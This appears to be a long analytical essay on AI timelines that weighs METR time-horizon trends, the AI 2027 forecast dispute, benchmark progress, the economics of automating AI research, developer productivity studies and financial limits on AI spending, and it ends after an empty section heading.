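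METR's newest update is aptly titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

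### How much the assumptions matter

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its own choices affected the results. It focused on Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the top of the task suite.

| Assumption | Effect on recent models |
|---|---|
| The mix of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the curve | Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% |
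| Including tasks that are public | Leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, but has little effect on most other models' |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting them might lower the 50% horizon by about 30% (anything from 0% to 60%) and raise the 80% horizon by about 20% |

The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. The whole curve has to flatten to fit them, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR improved Opus 4.6's record by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

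The drop in the estimate when public tasks are excluded comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate. The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the strongest models look more capable than they are.

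Most of these corrections would lower the 50% horizons, but they would change a forecast relatively little. If growth is exponential, a horizon measured at twice its true length makes the forecast too early by one doubling time, or three and a half months at the recent pace. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The test did not account for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true trend is faster than the published one.

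Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a doubt about the scale. Across the task suite, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2023 and 2024 may be an artefact. The later growth can't be, because the horizon still doubled about every three and a half months between o1, at 40 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, 14 months later.

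### Extending the line

Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The table shows the same calculation for a work-year and ten work-years, using both the recent doubling time and the older one.

| Task length | Doublings | At 105 days each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
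| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The starting point makes little difference. At the faster pace, starting from 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, moves the dates about three months later, and starting from 55 hours moves them about six months earlier. Requiring more reliability delays the dates somewhat more. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which is two doublings shorter, so the dates for 80% success are seven months later in the fast column and 14 months later in the slow one.

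The choice between the two columns matters most, and there is a good argument for the slower one. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that followed the January update, attributed the recent pace largely to reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and reward its successes. AI companies at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply the amount quickly. Once it takes up a large share of the computing power used for training, it can grow only as fast as that total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected the seven-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate was still that AGI would arrive in three years.

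By October 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate covers one company and is based on benchmark scores, not task lengths. But forecasters who expected the longer-term trend to hold have had to revise their forecasts, including Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

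### Which length would count as AGI?

Nobody knows which row of the table, if any, corresponds to AGI. METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do any job with an eight-hour day. METR's freelancers lack an employee's knowledge of the colleagues, the history and the unwritten rules. METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

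Long tasks may also need different abilities from short ones. METR counts a task as long only when later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Perhaps doing long tasks well takes a limited set of skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, which work at any length once an AI has them. In that case the horizon would rise sharply at some point, and the dates in the table would be too late. Or perhaps a ten-year project depends mainly on judgement and experience that self-contained tasks never require. Then an AI could reach the bottom row of the table and still fall well short of AGI.

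### The dispute over the curve in *AI 2027*

The original forecast behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to the first of these possibilities. In one of its two methods, the forecasters put roughly 40% probability on a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The times for all the later doublings then have a finite sum:

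4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

On this curve the horizon doubles infinitely many times in under four years, and so becomes infinite before the end of 2029.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so on this curve AI's current abilities barely affect the latest possible date. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035. The forecasters had given no range for the 10% and, in titotal's view, little reason for choosing it. They had also added a speed-up for AI-assisted research, and with it the model's central curves fitted METR's past measurements badly.

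titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The past data could not show which was right, so the forecast depended on the arguments for choosing a curve.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published and accepted parts of it. He agreed that a graph the group had publicised did not represent the model's output. His revised version gave the 10% a range, and generally put the dates a year or two later. The forecasters also replied that they preferred their other method, which uses the curve over a shorter stretch and relies on it less. titotal was unpersuaded, because that method replaced much of the curve with direct guesses about the remaining gaps.

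Lifland and his colleagues kept the faster-than-exponential curve. They argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones, because it involves fewer new skills. They also suggested that a superhuman AI should be able to handle tasks of any length, though they conceded that METR's definition might never produce an infinite horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* develops that idea. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so if the horizon is defined as the length at which AI stops doing as well as people, it becomes infinite once AI's success rate falls no faster than theirs. That measure is coherent, but it compares AI with people who also fail at most very long tasks, so an AI could have an infinite horizon by this standard without being able to complete a year-long project.

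Later results have not settled the matter. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a forum commenter, tdko, noted that the faster-than-exponential line on *AI 2027*'s graph put that horizon at four hours by the end of the year. The line proved too fast, but only by a few months, since Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026. A plain exponential with a short doubling time would also have reached four hours by then. One of six possible futures sketched by titotal was a curve that levels off at ten hours, and the best models have probably passed that level.

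### Will there always be another benchmark?

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. One of the reasons he gave in July 2026 is that each time AI masters a benchmark it used to fail, people notice another ability it lacks. There might be one more layer of ability to master or ten, and we can't tell which from progress on the current benchmark. So even if METR's trend continues perfectly, it does not give a date for AGI.

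ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, looked like such a layer. It tests whether a system can work out what to do in interactive environments it has never seen. People could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. In a comment that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation had already called an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, a "meaningful step change" because it could solve new environments and learned to do so efficiently.

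People can no longer argue that current methods cannot produce an AI that copes with unfamiliar environments. Ord's point still holds, because it concerns abilities that no one has tested yet, but it now supports a shorter delay. If each new benchmark appears only after AI solves the last one, and each takes eight months to solve, as ARC-AGI-3 did, AI will solve ten more in less than seven years, or three more in two years. A delay of decades requires at least one ability that takes AI far longer to master than ARC-AGI-3 did.

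### Progress where answers can be checked

Ord's other argument suggests what such an ability might be. The largest recent gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times while training reinforces whatever worked. In most other work, a computer can't check the result, or the check takes too long. Ord says an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

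In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*, Claude has since helped shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and other proofs have followed, some from Google.

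AI can now solve problems whose answers people don't already know, and it can contribute to work that defeats the best human experts. Ord had claimed only that AI had not shown it could choose worthwhile mathematical questions or invent whole new branches of mathematics. The proof of a conjecture posed by Bernhard Riemann does not settle whether it can.

The proof also fits Ord's argument about checking, since no field has better checks than formal mathematics. In the same month, models did poorly on work that lacks such checks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Mathematicians had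 failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, while a person can judge an argument in an afternoon, so the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI when the tasks come from such different fields.

### Messy work

Most jobs include a lot of work that can't be scored automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, drawing on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. No METR task involves other agents, who might cooperate or compete. Few require the solver to conserve a scarce resource or penalise a mistake severely. METR has also found that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge its work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

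The best evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks completed by the company's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So AI is improving at messy work too, though from a much lower level than METR's tests would suggest.

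Naam concludes from such data that the gap between benchmarks and reality is growing. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations of METR's trend give times 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

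METR's formula helps reconcile Naam's pessimism with OpenAI's rising success rates. If the shorter OpenAI tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six, the 50% horizon rose from about 55 minutes in March to about 140 in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two groups of tasks are very little data for fitting a curve, but the pattern makes sense if agents have begun to manage some long tasks while still failing many short ones.

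If the task horizon for messy work is shorter but grows at the same rate, the delay is modest. A horizon ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, which is about one year if horizons double every 105 days and two years if they double every seven months. Messy work is a much bigger obstacle if reliability keeps growing slowly, because someone has to check work that succeeds only half the time. Where no program can do the checking, that may take nearly as long as doing the work. Extending the horizon at 80% success from 17 minutes to a work-month takes about nine doublings, or less than three years at the faster pace and a little over five at the slower.

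## Will automating AI research speed progress up enough?

Most people who make five-year forecasts expect AI to improve faster than METR's past trend because they think AI will take over AI research, as it does in *AI 2027*. The extreme version of this is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI finds better algorithms, those algorithms make it a better researcher, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips.

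### When a feedback loop accelerates

Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Engineers use computers to design better chips, yet the chip industry has needed ever more research effort to keep up its rate of progress. Human population growth, however, accelerated for most of history, because more people grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 60 years from 1.6 billion and 40 from 3.2 billion.

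AI progress will accelerate in the same way only if better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. Davidson and his co-authors express the balance as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in quality when the total effort ever put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to the quality of its software. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take this long:

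| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 8 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1 year 1 month |

Estimates of r for past software vary widely. Davidson and colleagues cite 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. For AI research today, they give 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range. They put the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50%, leaving aside anything people might do to slow it. The chance rises to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if robots build the chips as well. In every case the acceleration must eventually end, because r falls as a technology approaches its physical limits.

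A five-year forecast needs better than even odds that r exceeds 1. Values of 0.8 and 1.2 are both well inside the range, but 0.8 gives a wait of eight years and 1.2 gives a wait of two. The table also counts the wait only from when AI does all the research, so the time to reach that point must be added.

### The slowest part of the work

Until then, people and machines share the job, and Amdahl's law limits how much the machines can help. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, worked it out for programs that run only partly in parallel. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

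1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour project at 30 times human speed, that part takes 2.7 hours. The other 20 hours remain, so the whole project goes 4.4 times as fast. If AI speeds up 95 of the hours by the same factor, the project takes about eight hours and goes 12 times as fast. If AI works at 300 times human speed but still does only 80 of the hours, the overall speedup rises only from 4.4 to 4.9 times.

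It therefore matters a great deal whether new algorithms let AI run on less computing power or let it do things it couldn't do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference. In its model, efficiency gives a company more AI research from each chip, while capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If an AI can't choose good experiments, a company running a million copies of it still has to wait for people to choose them.

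Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but in practice people shift toward work that has become easier. A laboratory that can produce code with almost no effort can switch to research that uses a lot of code. Because these shifts take time, the law is a better guide to the first year of automation than to the fifth.

Faster thinking does very little to shorten training, which the AI Futures Project at first left out of its takeoff model. If a training run takes three months, a company gets at most four generations of AI a year. It could stop each run after six weeks, but on the same chips that halves the computation, so a new algorithm would have to be twice as efficient to match the longer run. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need no retraining. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would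 keep at least six months between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. A six-month delay would rule out a takeoff lasting weeks, but it would take up only a tenth of a five-year window.

### Can more thinking make up for less computing?

Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, which takes chips. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold, most of the new researchers may end up waiting for chips.

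Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is below 1, computing power sets a ceiling on the speed of progress, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses the standard formula:

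speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here C is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. Holding C at 1 and raising L gives these speed-ups:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, progress on today's chips could never be more than about six times as fast as it is now.

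Forethought thinks the factory figure is too low for AI research. Economists estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter. In one survey, eight AI researchers imagined a company whose every researcher was as good as its best, and their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. Better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a ceiling would hardly matter until the explosion was well under way. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance of a full explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing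 hardware.

A five-year forecast doesn't require anything so extreme. Even a fourfold speedup would fit four years of progress into one, and on the manufacturing figure a hundredfold increase in labour would achieve that. This argument alone supports a longer timeline only if σ is near 0.5 or the extra labour arrives late.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which means that computing power and employees replace each other easily. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and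 a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the same spending pattern. Over the decade, companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing. A unit of computation was getting cheaper relative to wages, so companies appear to have been replacing researchers with computing. But a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of computation fell. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

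The data are too limited to show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 company-years of data and no figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their second calculation. Forethought also has a good objection to the second calculation, which is that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank. Growing research staffs might have made up for the lost capacity, but not if extra staff were useless without extra experiments.

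A company could test whether extra staff or extra chips speed up its research more by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips, then comparing their progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest this experiment in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers what they would gain from twice the people or twice the chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree too widely for further theorising to settle the question.

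### How much faster does AI make programmers?

Measurements of how much AI already speeds up programmers range from a slowdown to a fourfold speedup. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

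METR started a second trial that August, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits took 4% less. Those figures correspond to coding uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers both figures too low, because the developers most enthusiastic about AI were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing, and it had trouble timing people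 who ran several AI agents at once.

Suppose, for example, that AI makes 30% of a developer's work ten times faster, and the developer keeps all of that work out of the trial. If the rest goes 1.04 times faster, the trial records a speed-up of 1.04 times, but the true speed-up across all the developer's work is 1.4 times. For the true speed-up to be 4 times, the developer would have to keep out more than 80% of their work, and METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour large hidden gains, and estimated a speed-up of 20%.

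Selection alone therefore can't explain why Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. They were using Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than anyone in METR's trial had, and they work at the company that built it. They were also estimating their own productivity, which METR has found people do badly. People may also count work that nobody would have done before AI, which is useful but saves no time. Cunningham and colleagues cite another METR survey, in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2. The true figure at Anthropic that spring was probably well above 1.2 and somewhat below 4.

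Faster coding also speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor. If coding is half of the labour in AI research and becomes four times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.6. The AI Futures Project quotes a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labour. Staff could therefore report a speed-up of 4 in a survey even if research sped up by a factor of less than 2.

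### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used the reported uplift to check whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the productivity of AI research, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, roughly 60% of the required gain, and that share has been growing.

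If its strength stayed constant, a loop at 60% would still eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would. Each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, and 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as one older estimate found. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough.

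In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to the higher estimates by writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders' estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Anyone who overestimates a model's training compute will attribute gains to chips that came from better algorithms.

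There are also reasons to doubt that automation will speed progress up enough. If the research effort is also growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold goes back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If engineers exaggerate their uplift, the 9% is too high. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that experiments are a bottleneck. Even if algorithms account for most of the progress, discovering them can still depend on chips.

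### Choosing what to try

The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which a model reads two proposals for safety research and tries to pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. This is fair evidence that models improved little at this skill during a year of rapid progress elsewhere. It isn't good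 evidence that they got worse, because with only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points.

The agents at Anthropic could try an idea, measure the failure and try again, while a model taking TASTE had only its own judgement. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research that fit this pattern. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks where a computer can verify the outcome.

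Poor judgement matters less when experiments need little computing power. If an expert's ideas work one time in five and an AI's work one time in 20, the AI needs four times as many experiments to find something useful. Those extra experiments are easy to run on small models. On a near-frontier model, each failure may tie up chips that the company wanted for something else, so poor judgement makes the computing bottleneck worse. How far AI can get depends on how much of the progress in large models comes from ideas that researchers can test on small ones.

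### Better only at what someone can measure

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if AI took over AI research and benchmark scores rose sharply, the resulting AI would not be superintelligent in any general sense. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies have nothing for them to practise on for most of what matters. Programmers have left an enormous record of their actual work, but for negotiating, running a company or winning an election, there is mostly commentary. Reed compares training on it to teaching a chess program from chess journalism. Making AI learn more from each example won't help if the examples don't exist. Simulations have a similar problem, because a simulator can't include what customers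 or rivals would want before anyone has dealt with them. Even in programming, Reed notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a compatible result with a model that separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve at an explosive rate while broad capabilities grew no faster than before. The loop might also stall by itself. If one component of training is already at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency, and then the company has to wait for progress on components that AI is worse at improving.

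Reed expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, after companies have used AI throughout the economy and learned from the results. The argument is weakest in its account of learning. A person negotiating a treaty for the first time can draw on other experience, and an AI that learned as flexibly as people do could learn what it needed after deployment. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such an AI without many real problems to test it on. GPT-6.2 Astra has since learned to solve ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments, which is some evidence that they could, though in those environments it is clear whether an attempt has succeeded. Reed's argument also matters to a five-year forecast only to the extent that a takeover requires skills that can't be practised in a data centre.

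### Ege Erdil's 20 years

Ege Erdil's 2025 forecast for Epoch AI combines several of these doubts. His median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He saw no reason why AI research should be much easier to automate than other remote jobs, because researchers' daily work involves messy details that coding tests leave out. He expected the need for experiments and real-world data to limit any explosion in software alone. He gave a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would go ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled.

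Erdil estimated a date by extrapolating the revenue of NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips. Workers in remote-capable jobs earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in poorer countries, roughly $20 trillion worldwide. If NVIDIA's revenue had kept growing at its average percentage rate, it would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil settled on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings on this path take about 26 years.

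Erdil checked the answer against computing power. In 20 years, if computing prices keep falling as they have, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the processing power of all human brains combined. He expects AI to need at least as much computation as a person for most jobs, because evolution has made the brain efficient at the ordinary, practical tasks that are hardest for machines.

As with every other trend in the field, nobody knows whether this trend measures the right thing. A company could automate its own research long before its sales reached $20 trillion. The slowdown also hasn't appeared in the revenue of AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates has been growing about threefold a year, and tenfold at Anthropic. Erdil's best precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed by a factor of ten.

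Recent evidence counts more strongly against another part of the forecast. Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, but METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A doubling is still far from the tenfold acceleration to which Erdil gave a 10% chance, and it happened while the world's supply of AI chips was more than tripling every year.

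## What could slow AI development from outside the laboratory?

The AI Futures Project's dates assume the fastest feasible development, so they estimate when AI *could* reach a milestone and should be earlier than estimates of when it *will*. Until August 2026, the group's supplementary notes implied that the dates already allowed for outside slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its forecasters had in fact thought little about such slowdowns, and some were leaving them out. They chose to forecast the fastest feasible date because they think it is more informative than a guess about how likely each degree of slowdown is, but readers who want to know when AI will reach a milestone still have to make that guess.

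If nothing can push development past the fastest feasible pace, the actual date is the feasible date plus a delay of zero or more. To work out how much later a forecast should be, a forecaster needs a probability for each length of delay:

P(AGI within 5 years) = the sum, over each delay d, of P(delay is d) × P(AGI feasible within 5 − d years)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of being feasible within five years, 40% within four and 15% within two. The forecaster also expects a 60% chance of no delay, a 25% chance of a one-year delay and a 15% chance of a three-year delay. The chance that AGI arrives within five years is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 15%, or about 42%.

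This sum assumes that delays are equally likely however fast AI is advancing. Governments are probably more likely to step in when progress is alarmingly fast, which would take more probability away from the earliest dates. Adjusting for chip shortages could also count the same limit twice, because the AI Futures Project's model already forecasts how fast the chip supply will grow. Only a shortage worse than that forecast should move the model's dates.

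### Spending

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The first four spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending had been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations had been growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed operating cash from around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can keep up the pace only by borrowing, selling shares or running down their savings.

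Spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, overtook its cash flow earlier than Epoch AI's trend had projected, which was around the start of 2027. Cai and Sriram (2026), in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, report that Alphabet burned $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.1 billion in the third. These were its first quarters of negative cash flow in 22 years as a public company. It still plans to spend significantly more in 2027.

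Lenders are covering more and more of the cost of AI development. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 figure, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank said the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, but did not say when that might happen.

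Anthropic's spending commitments are especially large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Of the total, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $195 billion over the next four quarters, and the $70 billion would be a little over a third of that. If revenue stopped growing, the $70 billion would exceed the year's sales of $68 billion.

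Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. Suppliers that profit from the project reassured the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for them. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the protected lending.

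This is good evidence that AI companies can borrow tens of billions of dollars in a good year. Anthropic's total commitments are about 18 times as large. The Bank fears that trouble could spread through guarantees between suppliers and customers, among other ways.

### Growth that happens only once

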